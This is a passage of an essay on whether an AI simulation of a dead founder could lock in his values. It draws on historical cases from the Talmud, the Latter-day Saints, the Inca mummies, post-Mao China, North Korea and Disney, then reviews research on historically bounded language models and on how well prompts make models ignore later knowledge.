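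Eliezer tries every argument he has and persuades nobody. He then calls on a carob tree to prove him right, and it moves a hundred cubits. A stream flows backwards for him, and the walls of the study hall begin to fall until Rabbi Joshua scolds them for interfering. Finally a voice from heaven announces that the law agrees with Eliezer in every case. Joshua answers with a verse from Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." A later rabbi, Jeremiah, explains that people no longer take instructions from heavenly voices, because the Torah God gave at Sinai tells them to follow the majority. Years afterwards, the prophet Elijah reports that God smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

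The story is a legend, so it is evidence of how rabbis justified their authority, not of how any actual vote went. The rabbis boldly reinterpret Exodus 23:2 to support majority rule, since in context the verse warns against following a crowd into wrongdoing. But in the story, God accepts their reading.

The same principle appears in a story about laws lost when Moses died. In AlHaTorah's text of the tractate Temurah, the people forget three thousand laws while mourning him and ask his successor, Joshua, to recover them from heaven. He too replies that the Torah is not in heaven. Later leaders give the same answer, according to a summary of the passage, *Temurah 16a-b* (2012). Even if a simulated Moses could recite the lost laws, on Joshua's reasoning the community would still have to work them out for itself.

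Majority rule would therefore survive a founder's objection, as long as the community gave him no special vote. But it doesn't guarantee moral progress. The majority in the story takes the stricter view of the oven, which is mistaken if the heavenly voice is right. The Talmud also doesn't apply the principle consistently. Sefaria's *The Rabbinic Concept of Oral Torah* reproduces a passage in which the schools of Hillel and Shammai argue for three years, until a heavenly voice declares that both speak the words of the living God but that the law follows Hillel. A community that wanted to obey a simulated founder could cite that precedent.

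After Eliezer lost the argument in the oven story, the rabbis burned everything he had declared pure and ostracised him. When he wept, a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley were damaged, and his prayers later killed Rabban Gamaliel, the leader who had approved the ban. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* quotes the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, who concludes that God accepts majority rule but not as an excuse for causing pain. A majority that can overrule a founder can also mistreat the people who agree with him.

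### Living offices that outrank dead ones

Some communities give the current holder of an office more authority than any of his predecessors. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which Joseph Smith founded in 1830, regards its president as a living prophet. In 1852 Smith's successor, Brigham Young, announced that Black men could not be ordained to the priesthood, which most other male members receive. The church also barred Black men and women from its most important temple ceremonies. Young taught that Black men could not receive the priesthood until all of Adam's other descendants had had the chance.

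In June 1978 the church's president, Spencer W. Kimball, announced a revelation that opened the priesthood to every worthy man regardless of race. He did not have to show that Young's condition had been met or that Young had meant something else. Two months later Bruce R. McConkie, an apostle who had defended the restriction in print, told church teachers, "Forget everything that I have said", and to do the same with anything Young or anyone else had said that contradicted the new revelation. Another apostle, Ezra Taft Benson, stated the general rule in a 1980 speech. He warned against people who set dead prophets against living ones, and said that "the living prophets always take precedence".

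Under that rule, a simulated Young's objections would not change the result. The Chinese Communist Party's living leaders relied on a similar power when they formally criticised Mao in 1981. But living leaders can also block change. Kimball's predecessors had the same authority he did, and for 126 years none of them used it to end the restriction.

Twelver Shi'ism, the largest branch of Shi'i Islam, has a comparable rule for ordinary believers, who follow the rulings of a leading jurist. Encyclopaedia of Islam's *Mardjaʿ-i Taklid* defines such a jurist as a model for others "during his lifetime", and records that al-Karaki, who died in 1534, attacked the idea of following a dead one. IMAM, a Shi'i organisation in the United States, now tells believers whose jurist has died to either choose a living one or get a living jurist's permission to keep following the dead one.

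One reason for requiring a living jurist, IslamQuest explains, is that old problems turn into new ones, and only a living jurist can derive rulings for them. A simulation that could answer new questions would weaken that reason, though it would not meet the requirement itself. IslamQuest's own view, however, permits a believer to begin by following a dead jurist outside social matters, and makes this obligatory if he was more learned than the living one. On that view, a believer who trusted a simulation of the most learned jurist in history might have a duty to follow it.

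Both communities would also have to decide whether an emulation counts as living, because the rule protects change only while people agree that the founder is dead. If Latter-day Saints accepted an emulation of their president as the president himself, the office would never fall vacant and no successor could overrule him.

### Amendment and schism

Formal amendment lets a community change a text without claiming that its authors would approve. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, except as punishment for a crime, and made the argument between Phillips and Douglass largely irrelevant. Its supporters needed enough votes in Congress and the states, not proof that Madison had wanted abolition, and they got those votes only after a civil war had broken the slaveholders' power.

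The same amendment procedure had nearly been used to protect slavery. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery within a state, but the states did not ratify it. A constitution can be amended whatever a founder says, unless the rules give him a veto or his followers have enough votes to block the change.

When people can't change an institution, they can leave it. John Wesley, the English clergyman who founded Methodism, published a pamphlet against slavery in 1774, and the early rules of American Methodists forbade buying and selling people. In 1844 the church's governing conference told a bishop who had acquired slaves through marriage to stop serving while he owned them. Southern Methodists broke away to form their own church the next year, and in 1858 they removed the rule against slave-trading. The two churches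 did not reunite until 1939.

A simulated Wesley would almost certainly have condemned the southern church, but he probably could not have prevented the split. The southerners already had his pamphlet and ignored it. Their revision replaced a correct teaching with a wrong one, so a tradition's ability to revise itself over its founder's objections is not always an advantage.

Schism also depends on dissenters being able to leave. The southern Methodists kept their buildings and most of their members because no authority could force them to stay. A group that rejected the founder could not organize separately under the kind of dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

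### How slowly traditions revise themselves

Critics of the fourth position object that these methods took generations and that people suffered in the meantime. Americans held millions of people in slavery during the 78 years between the Philadelphia convention and the Thirteenth Amendment. By Noonan's account, the strict ban on profit from loans lasted at least four centuries.

Even the tradition that tells the story of the oven, in which rabbis overrule a voice from heaven, has left some problems unsolved. In Orthodox Jewish law, a woman whose husband refuses to give her a bill of divorce cannot remarry. Rabbis have tried to help such women for many centuries, and some now use prenuptial agreements that make refusal expensive, but they have not found a general solution that most authorities accept.

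Defenders can reply that slow revision is the opposite of lock-in, since a rule that disappears after 700 years was entrenched but not permanent. Delay also protects good rules. Fewer Methodists might have abandoned their founder's opposition to slavery if doing so had been harder.

A simple calculation shows how much this reply proves. Suppose a tradition has a 10% chance of correcting a particular bad rule in each generation, and a simulated founder who defends the rule cuts that chance to 5%.

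| Generations | Chance of correction without the simulation | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 40 | 99% | 87% |

With the simulation, the average wait for a correction doubles from 10 generations to 20, or from about 250 years to 500. That would be terrible for anyone living under the rule, but the tradition would still be very likely to correct it eventually. Lock-in requires the chance of correction per generation to fall almost to zero and stay there.

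A simulated founder who could only argue would be unlikely to lock in old values, since his followers could still outvote him, appoint a leader who outranks him, amend his text or leave. A founder with a veto over amendments and a permanent seat in the highest office, in an institution nobody could leave, could block all four. The historical cases offer little reassurance about such an institution, because in every one of them the people who wanted change could still do at least one of these things.

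## What happened where dead leaders kept their authority

Nobody has yet lived under a simulated founder, but several communities have treated a dead leader as someone who still owned property, held office or had final authority, and living people had to speak for him. The Incas did this with their emperors, the Chinese Communist Party with Mao Zedong, North Korea with Kim Il Sung and, less formally, the Walt Disney Company with Walt Disney. These cases show who spoke for the dead leader, what power they gained, whether his values or only his followers' interests lasted, and what ended or changed the arrangement.

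### The Inca royal mummies

The Incas ruled much of western South America from Cuzco, in present-day Peru, from around 1400 until the Spanish invasion of the 1530s. When an emperor died, attendants preserved his body, and his descendants formed a household called a *panaqa* to look after it. According to Lane (2022), in *Inca Political Power*, the heir inherited only the dead man's authority, and everything else stayed with the mummy. Covey and Dalton (2025), in *Economies of the Inca World*, explain that dead emperors and empresses still owned the estates that supported their descendants. The historian Christopher Heaney writes in *Inca Mummy* that the household also regularly consulted its mummy about royal marriages.

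The fullest eyewitness account is Pedro Pizarro's *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru*. He was a young relative of Francisco Pizarro, who led the invasion. Every day, he wrote, servants carried the mummies into Cuzco's main plaza, seated them in order of age, burned food for them and poured out maize beer so that the dead and the living could toast each other. An important man and a woman attended each mummy. When these two wanted something, such as a meal or an outing to another mummy's house, they said it was the dead man's will.

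Pedro Pizarro learned how this worked soon after the Spaniards entered Cuzco in 1533. A captain fighting on their side wanted to marry a woman in a dead lord's service, and Francisco Pizarro sent Pedro, his relative, to ask for her. Pedro expected to meet a living man, but he found a wrapped body on a litter, with a spokesman on one side and a woman on the other. The interpreter gave the message. After a silence, the spokesman looked at the woman, apparently to find out what she wanted, and both then announced that the dead lord wished the bride to go. Pedro thought they agreed because Francisco had wished it.

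The mummy's answer therefore suited the man whose army had just occupied the city, as the third position predicts. Charles Mann's history *1491*, which Laboratorium's *A Dozen Immortal Emperors Jostling for Position* quotes at length, describes female mediums who spoke for different mummies and backed different claimants to the Inca throne. Pizarro instead met a man and a woman who spoke for the mummy. In both accounts, the speakers belonged to the dead man's household, which lived off his estate.

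A dead Inca emperor's authority did not depend on a good likeness. Each ruler also had stone "brothers", called *wawqi*, which owned land and had servants both before and after his death. Dean (2010), in *The After-life of Inka Rulers*, argues that the Incas regarded these stones as the ruler himself, whatever they looked like, rather than as portraits or substitutes. One chronicler described a *wawqi* shaped like a fish. Some may have contained the ruler's hair and fingernail clippings. People who accept an object as their founder may not need it to resemble him.

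A dead Inca emperor's household clearly kept its wealth and rank, but it is hard to say whether his values survived in this way. The Incas left no written record of what a particular ruler believed, so nobody can compare his opinions with those his attendants later announced.

### Huascar's threat to the dead

Land that belonged to a mummy was not available to the next emperor. If each dead ruler's household kept a tenth of the land that earlier households had not taken, then after ten reigns the dead would own 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the original land. The real proportions are unknown, but Covey and Dalton report that little farmland near Cuzco was unoccupied by the early sixteenth century. Huayna Capac, who ruled shortly before the invasion, reportedly used 150,000 workers to move a river and create new fields, some of which he gave to the dead.

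Many scholars think this pressure helped drive Inca conquests. The archaeologist Geoffrey Conrad made the case in *Cultural Materialism, Split Inheritance, and the Expansion of Ancient Peruvian Empires*, first published in 1981. He rejected explanations based on material needs and compared the Incas with the Chimú, a coastal Peruvian state with similar institutions. Heaney agrees that heirs who inherited only a title had a strong reason to conquer territory for their own future mummies. If they are right, a rule protecting the property of the dead changed the lives of millions in the conquered provinces.

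The theory is plausible but difficult to test. An emperor who needed income could also raise taxes or, like Huayna Capac, reclaim land. The cause of the conquests is also hard to establish because historians aren't sure when they began. The chronicles date the first campaigns beyond the Cuzco region to about 1438, but Covey and Dalton cite radiocarbon evidence that the Incas had reached north-west Argentina by around 1400.

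Huayna Capac's son Huascar tried to end the system. He complained that the mummies had the best of everything even though they did not need to eat. Pizarro heard that he threatened to bury them all and take their possessions, so that there would be "no more dead, but only living". Many leading nobles served the mummies and lived well by doing so. According to Pizarro, they came to hate Huascar, and some of his captains deserted or let themselves be beaten in the civil war against his half-brother Atahualpa. Atahualpa's forces captured and killed Huascar in 1532, before he could carry out the plan.

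Huascar's fate is the best historical evidence that a dead ruler's authority can become very hard to remove. A mummy's attendants had reason to defend it even if they didn't believe in its wishes, because they would lose their living if the emperor buried it. An institution that gave a simulated founder its own endowment and paid staff would create a similar group of defenders.

Outsiders ended the arrangement. Atahualpa's household had already burned one enemy mummy, that of Topa Inca, but the others kept their followers for a quarter century after the conquest. Dean explains that Spanish officials came to see the mummies as dangerous because people still consulted them and they could inspire resistance. In 1559 Juan Polo de Ondegardo, the magistrate of Cuzco, rounded up the mummies he could find and sent them to Lima.

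Almost all of this comes from people with something to gain. Pizarro saw the mummies himself, but he finished his account in 1571 and knew Huascar's story only secondhand. He also recorded a different reason for Huascar's unpopularity, that he never ate in the plaza with his people. Covey and Dalton take the confiscation plan from Juan de Betanzos, who had married Atahualpa's chief wife and, according to an introduction to his *Narrative of the Incas*, relied on her memories and those of other Incas. Her circle had reason to portray Huascar as impious. Spanish writers could also justify the conquest more easily by presenting Inca religion as a fraud by greedy attendants.

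Several witnesses agree that the Inca mummies owned property and had spokespeople, and Polo de Ondegardo probably would not have hunted them down if they had been unimportant. The evidence that Huascar lost the war because he threatened the mummies is much weaker.

### China after Mao

When Mao died on 9 September 1976, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had little standing of his own. His best claim to lead was a note in which Mao had told him, "With you in charge, I am at ease." On 7 February 1977, China's leading official publications ran a joint editorial promising to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. People soon called this policy the "Two Whatevers".

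Because the editorial upheld every decision of Mao's, it also upheld the verdicts against many people who were still alive. In April 1976 the party had dismissed Deng Xiaoping, one of its most capable administrators, on Mao's proposal. It had also condemned as counter-revolutionaries the crowds who gathered in Tiananmen Square that month to mourn the premier, Zhou Enlai. Many other officials had lost their posts or their freedom in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's decade-long campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society.

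Deng answered in May 1977 by reminding colleagues that Mao had admitted to mistakes and had said he would be satisfied if later generations judged him 70% right and 30% wrong. Anyone who accepted everything Mao said would therefore have to accept that some of it was mistaken. Party elders were also pressing Hua to bring Deng back, and Deng returned to his posts that July, even though the Two Whatevers had seemed to require his exclusion.

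Deng's allies then attacked the principle. On 11 May 1978 the newspaper *Guangming Daily* published "Practice Is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth". Hu Fuming, a philosophy teacher at Nanjing University, wrote the first draft, and colleagues of the reformer Hu Yaobang revised it. The article quoted Mao to argue that people must test every theory, including his, against results. A few weeks later Deng told an army conference that the essence of Mao's thought was to "seek truth from facts". The phrase comes from an ancient Chinese history, but Mao had made it a party slogan in the 1940s. By December the leadership had reversed the verdict on the Tiananmen mourners and turned from class struggle to economic modernisation.

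On 27 June 1981 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on the party's history. The committee held Mao chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution but ranked his achievements above his errors. It also defined "Mao Zedong Thought" as the collective wisdom of the party, which meant that his mistakes were not part of it. Under this definition, Mao could be wrong about Mao Zedong Thought, so if a simulated Mao had protested, the party could have replied that the doctrine did not belong to him.

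The reversal took less than five years, which fits both the third position and the fourth. Other traditions have used similar methods, such as crediting a new ruling to an old master. It is hard to tell how much the arguments mattered, because Deng also had powerful friends in the army and the party, and his side might have won without the slogan. But the slogan let officials who had spent their careers praising Mao change course without admitting they had been wrong to follow him.

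A simulation would have made this more difficult. In 1977 Hua would have controlled any official simulation of Mao and could have had it repeat Mao's 1976 judgment on Deng. Deng's supporters would have had to argue that Mao's writings from the 1930s and 1940s represented him better than a machine answering in his voice did. They might have built a rival simulation from those writings, and the two sides would then have argued about which period of Mao's life best represented him.

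Deng wanted to keep the authority of Mao's name. In March 1979 he listed Mao Zedong Thought and the leadership of the Communist Party among four principles that nobody could challenge. That October a court sentenced Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had called for democracy, to 15 years in prison. The party had abandoned many of Mao's policies but kept the one-party state he founded.

Deng's attempt to bind his successors supports part of the second position. He thought that letting leaders serve for life had helped cause the disasters under Mao, and the constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive terms. In 2018, 21 years after Deng's death, the national legislature removed the limit, with only two votes against. The rule might have protected the country from another ruler for life, but no court or opposition party could defend it against a leader who wanted to stay.

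### North Korea's eternal president

Kim Il Sung led North Korea from its foundation in 1948 until he died in July 1994. Four years later, a revised constitution named him the country's "eternal President" and left no such office for anyone living. Few dead leaders have held a higher formal position, but the presidency had no power once its holder could not give orders. His son Kim Jong Il ruled as chairman of the National Defence Commission. Reserving the title for Kim Il Sung prevented anyone else from becoming president and reminded people that the country's ruler was his son.

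The living leader could also take an office reserved for the dead. Kim Jong Il died in 2011, and the party made him its "eternal General Secretary" the following year. In 2021 his son, Kim Jong Un, became general secretary.

In North Korea, only the ruling member of the Kim family could safely say what the dead leaders wanted. In March 2018 Kim Jong Un told the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that he was committed to removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula, in accordance with the will of his father and grandfather. Yet the constitution had described the country as a nuclear-armed state since 2012, and in 2022 a new law declared that status irreversible. Kim could use his predecessors' wishes in a negotiation without letting them restrain the weapons programme.

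Kim Jong Un later abandoned reunification with the South, a central aim of his father and grandfather. Kim Il Sung had tried to reunify Korea by force in 1950, and in 1972 his government agreed with the South that reunification should be peaceful. In 2001 Kim Jong Il put up a large arch in Pyongyang to honour his father's reunification proposals. At the end of 2023 Kim Jong Un declared that North and South Korea were separate, hostile states, and in January 2024 he called the arch an eyesore and had it demolished.

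By 2026 the change had reached North Korea's ruling party charter and constitution. In September a South Korean research institute released the full text of the charter. The party had removed "peaceful unification" and references to the achievements of Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il, according to IANS's *North Korea drops unification goal, cements Kim as sole leader* (2026). The national assembly had also revised the constitution in March, and an official website published the text in November. The revised constitution treats South Korea as a separate state and no longer commits the country to reunification, according to Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026). Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (2026) reported that it also strengthens the leader's authority.

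The preamble to North Korea's 2026 constitution still makes "Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism" the state's sole guiding principle, according to Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*. But it no longer calls the founder, Kim Il Sung, the eternal president, or an eternal leader, a title he had shared with his son since 2016. It now requires officials to conduct all state affairs according to "the leader's ideas and intentions", which in practice means those of Kim Jong Un.

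Of these cases, North Korea gives the clearest support for the third position. The state gave its founder a permanent title, named its ideology after him and punished people who insulted him, but his grandson reversed one of his best-known policies by abandoning the hope of peaceful reunification. This was a large moral change, though few outsiders would call it progress.

Some people might have welcomed a Kim Il Sung who could hold his successors to his commitments to peaceful reunification or a peninsula without nuclear weapons. Those commitments failed because only the leader they were meant to restrain was entitled to interpret them. If Kim Jong Un had owned a simulation of his grandfather, he could have had its developers change its views on South Korea. A simulation that someone else controlled might have embarrassed him, but he would not have allowed one to operate.

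Defenders of the first position can point out that the Kim family has ruled for 78 years, the party has no legal rivals, and nearly 30 years passed between Kim Il Sung's death and the open rejection of reunification. If he cared more about his family's rule than about reunification, he got most of what he wanted. But the regime has achieved this with prisons, informers and control of the army, and the eternal presidency probably contributed little.

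### Disney, Apple and the founder's opinion

After Walt Disney died in December 1966, managers at his company often asked what he would have done. Nobody was officially appointed to answer for him. Anyone who had worked with him could answer, so his former colleagues gained an informal veto over ideas that seemed unlike him. The studio kept making gentle family films as audiences' tastes changed, and by the early 1980s it had fallen well behind its competitors.

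The company still departed from Walt Disney's plans. He had imagined Epcot, in Florida, as a working city with 20,000 residents, but his successors opened it in 1982 as a theme park. People also disagreed about what loyalty to him required. When the animator Don Bluth left in 1979 and took a group of colleagues with him, he said the studio had abandoned the standards of Walt's time.

Disney's managers had begun to find ways around the problem before outsiders replaced them. In 1984 Ron Miller, the chief executive and Walt's son-in-law, created a separate label, Touchstone, which let the company make films for adults without putting the Disney name on them. Later that year, after a takeover bid and a revolt by shareholders, including Walt's nephew, the board replaced Miller with Michael Eisner, an executive from Paramount.

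Managers' devotion to Walt may explain less of the decline than people commonly believe. The studio had lost its most talented producer, and rivals were making more expensive films with bigger stars. The theme parks still earned a great deal of money. New managers also had an interest in describing the old ones as paralysed. Asking what Walt would have done need not lead to caution, since he had repeatedly risked the company on untested ideas. But his successors could copy his past decisions much more easily than guess how he would have changed his mind.

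Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, knew the story well. He had been on Disney's board since it bought his animation studio, Pixar, in 2006. Jobs died in October 2011. At a memorial Apple held for him, Tim Cook, who had succeeded him as chief executive, told employees that Jobs had advised him never to ask what Jobs would do. "Just do what's right," Jobs had said. Cook later explained that Jobs did not want Apple to repeat what had happened at Disney.

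Apple went on to do several things that Jobs had resisted or mocked. It began paying dividends in 2012, although he had preferred to keep the cash. In 2014 it released much larger phones, four years after he had predicted that nobody would buy a phone too big to hold comfortably. These examples show that Cook felt free to disagree, but they don't show that the advice was the reason. Competitors were selling many large phones, and he might have followed them even without it.

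The advice was itself an instruction from a dead founder, and it gave Cook a good answer to critics who quoted Jobs against him. Jobs did want some of his influence to last, and in 2008 he recruited the dean of Yale's business school to set up Apple University, which teaches managers how the company has made important decisions. Managers there study his reasoning but still have to reach their own conclusions.

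Hewlett-Packard shows what can happen without such advice. MacLellan (2022), in *Companies like Apple often invoke the spirit of their late founders*, recounts how chief executive Carly Fiorina promoted a $21 billion merger with Compaq in 2002, insisting that the company's dead founders, "Bill and Dave", would have approved. Their sons disagreed, partly because the merger involved mass layoffs, which the founders had always tried to avoid. Fiorina won the shareholders' vote by less than three percentage points. The sons could not be certain what their fathers would have wanted either, but their opposition meant that Fiorina was not the only one speaking for the founders.

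MacLellan also quotes the management scholar Viviane Sergi, who thinks leaders can invoke a founder more freely if they knew him personally. That advantage normally disappears as the founder's colleagues retire. A simulated founder could extend it indefinitely, because every new chief executive could claim to have asked him.

Some old companies have kept their founders' rules without this difficulty. Innan Sasaki, who has studied family firms in Kyoto, found leaders who still use centuries-old mottos such as "don't be greedy". Some leaders have reworded the rules or added to them. Defenders of the second position have this kind of binding in mind, since a short rule can remind people of a purpose and still let them decide how to apply it.

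### How much four cases can show

| Dead leader | Who spoke for him | Power that came with the role | What lasted | What changed or ended the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inca emperors | Attendants from the dead man's household | Estates, servants and a say in royal marriages | The household's wealth and rank | Spanish officials seized the mummies in 1559 |
| Mao Zedong | Hua Guofeng, then Deng and his allies | Control of policy, appointments and past verdicts | One-party rule | Deng's allies won power and issued the 1981 resolution |
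| Kim Il Sung | His son, then his grandson | Almost complete control of the state | The family's rule | His grandson rejected reunification |
| Walt Disney | Managers who had known him | An informal veto over new projects | A cautious style of film, for about 18 years | Poor film results and a change of management |

Followers gave up a dead leader's policies much sooner than the positions they held in his name, at least where the record is good enough to compare the two. Deng dropped Mao's economic programme but kept the party in power, and Kim Jong Un dropped his predecessors' goal of reunification with the South but kept his family in power. A simulated founder might likewise do more to keep a faction in power than to preserve the founder's values.

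Four cases cannot show how common these outcomes are. If only half of all such arrangements ever gave way, four chosen at random would still all have given way about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). These four are also not a random sample, because they are famous for something dramatic, such as a civil war, a public reversal or a takeover bid. Historians might overlook a community that quietly obeyed a dead leader for centuries, so famous cases probably make such authority look more fragile than it is.

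Individual cases can still disprove sweeping claims. North Korea shows that giving a founder a permanent office does not guarantee that his policies will last. Huascar's defeat, if Pizarro's account is correct, shows that living rulers cannot always dismiss the dead when they become inconvenient.

In all four cases, though, the dead leader was silent, and living people spoke for him. They could be frightened, as the mummy's attendants were in front of the Spaniards, or change their minds, and eventually they died too. These histories are a fair guide to a simulated founder whose owners can adjust its answers, but much less useful for predicting the effects of one that nobody could alter.

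Historians often suggest that Kim Il Sung chose his son as heir partly because he had seen Khrushchev denounce Stalin in 1956, three years after Stalin's death. Jobs had seen people at Disney keep asking what Walt Disney would have done, and he told Cook not to ask the same about him. Anyone who wanted a simulated founder to last could study the same history, and might decide to give it an income, a loyal staff and a legal right to contest its removal. This could be harder to undo than any of the four cases here.

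## Whether a simulation can represent a dead person faithfully

A simulated founder with an income and a loyal staff could stay in office even if it barely resembled the real one. Its fidelity determines whether it would keep the founder's values in power or someone else's. Judging that fidelity requires first deciding which of the founder's answers the simulation should match.

### What he would have said then, and what he would say now

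People who consult a dead founder may want to know what he would have said in his own time, knowing what he knew then (the historical question), or what he would say today if he knew what we know (the updated question). A judge who wants to know what the framers of a constitution meant is asking the historical question. A company that wants its founder's advice on buying a software firm is asking the updated question, since he never had a view on that firm.

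The two questions can have opposite answers. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) includes an exchange in which a user asked Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Talkie said it would not, because "the association would be injurious to him", and added that Black and white people should stay separate. If the founder of a college held that opinion when he died in 1930, and its trustees now ask a simulation of him whether to hire a Black professor, the historical answer is no.

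The updated answer depends on why he believed in separation. Harm to the child is a factual claim, and he could now learn that it is false. He should change his mind if the supposed harm was his only reason, but if he valued separation for its own sake, he could accept all the evidence and still refuse.

His answer also depends on how the simulation's builders assume he learns. They could give him a summary of the research and hold his values fixed, or they could imagine him living through the years since 1930, working with Black colleagues and hearing the arguments of the civil rights movement, which might change his values as well as his beliefs. If they let him choose his own reading, he might pick only authors he already agreed with. He could say yes or no depending on the procedure, and he left no instructions about which to use. At the extreme, a founder who had absorbed everything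 that changed other people's minds would agree with present-day views, and there would be little point in asking him.

The historical question therefore has a correct answer, even if nobody can find it, but the updated question has one only after somebody has chosen how the simulated person would learn.

### How developers build a bounded model

Historically bounded models are designed for the historical question, so their developers try to keep all later knowledge out of the training text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie as the largest such model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because later works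 are still under copyright in the United States.

All of this text had to come from scanned pages. Conventional scanning software makes many mistakes, which weaken the models trained on its output. For the same amount of computing, one such model reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

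The developers then had to find documents that were labeled with too early a date or contained later additions, such as a modern editor's footnotes. Their filter searched for anachronistic phrases but missed some. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

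Talkie also picked up modern habits when its developers taught it to hold a conversation. They began with questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Next, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Talkie's replies, and the training favoured those it rated higher. A last round used conversations between Talkie and another Claude model. After this training, one smaller version of Talkie wrote in lists, like a modern website.

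In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, on English text from 1700 to 1913. To teach it to answer questions, they used only example answers in which every word appeared in a passage from before 1913 or on a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". They then measured how much probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The probability fell for events after 1913, whereas a modern model's stayed fairly level. But they warn that it is hard to remove every leak from scanned archives.

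A training cutoff also doesn't make a model answer as if it were living at the cutoff date. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking 100 copies of Talkie what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. One reply to another question named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. When Breen asked 70 copies about themselves, the great majority of answers described men, often in London, with occupations such as physician or gentleman.

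Polay and colleagues complain that Talkie speaks confidently for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice", the sort of people who published in English at the time. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), in which people talked with Talkie, also warns against treating such a model as a person sampled from a historical population. A bounded model can at best supply the background to one founder's thinking. To represent him in particular, developers would have to add his own writings, and he may have disagreed with most of what his contemporaries published.

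### Why telling a modern model to forget is unreliable

A cheaper method is to instruct a modern language model to answer as if the year were, for example, 1850. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on three models. The models set aside later facts about 82.5% of the time when asked about them directly, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event merely affected the answer.

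One test question tells the model that its knowledge ends in 2018 and asks when the Tokyo Olympics will take place. The model should answer 2020, the year the organisers had planned. A model that answers 2021 has used information about the pandemic without mentioning it. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did better on such questions, succeeding between 48% and 72% of the time.

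*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on forecasting events they had learned about in training, which they were told to pretend not to know, and events that happened after their training. If the pretence had worked, their forecasts would have been no better for the first group than for the second. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, probably because training data covers elections and wars so heavily. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposes better prompts based on recall, but finds that some common ways of making a model reason step by step can worsen the problem.

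These experiments concern facts, but later moral views may leak in the same indirect way. A simulated opponent of women's suffrage might find his own arguments weak because the underlying model learned from a century of writers who thought they were. Nobody would see an anachronism in the reply if it never mentioned a later election.

Further training a modern model on old texts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) found that models trained from scratch on historical text kept periods apart better than modern models adapted to it.

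### Chronologic: 866 questions about the past

A model with knowledge of later events might still imitate the past well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) tests this with 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts written between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. For most questions, the model must fill a gap in a passage, write a new passage, or supply facts and inferences.

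Each question specifies a setting, because people in the same period disagreed as much as people do now. For example, one question is how Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who published a history in 1922, would probably have judged the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from an official report of 1882 that credited Macaulay, so it is authentic for the period but doesn't match Basu's view.

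The researchers scored models in two ways. For models whose inner workings are public, they measured the probability each model assigned to the genuine answer compared with the wrong ones. Talkie did best by this measure. On the fill-in questions, it favoured the genuine answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model.

The other method scores answers that models write freely. For 520 questions, a Claude model acts as judge, comparing the answer with the genuine one and passing it if it is at least as good. For the other 346, which allow partial credit, the judge compares many pairs of good and bad answers, and a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to chess ratings, gives each answer a strength *s*. Answer A should beat answer B with probability *s*ᴬ / (*s*ᴬ + *s*ᴮ), so an answer of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four.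 The researchers then convert strengths into scores on which genuine answers average 90.

| Model | Writing new passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 71.4 | 96.1 |

In tests with human readers, the chance that a reader would prefer the model with the higher score on the writing questions started at 50% and rose by about 5 percentage points for every 10 points between the two models' scores. At that rate, readers would choose GPT-5.6's answer over Talkie's about 69% of the time.

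Underwood and colleagues concluded that no model was fully persuasive. The best ones could match the style of a given year to within about four years, but they exaggerated the features of the past that seem strange today. In the models' Victorian dialogue, characters said "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't have, and women became implausibly pious. Similar exaggeration could make a simulated founder more old-fashioned than the real one was.

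Even a perfect score on Chronologic would not show that a model can represent a particular founder. Chronologic avoids famous authors, whose words a model may have memorised, and asks for a type of writer more often than a recognisable individual. It also uses a modern AI model as its main judge, although six human readers helped check the rankings.

### Copies of living people

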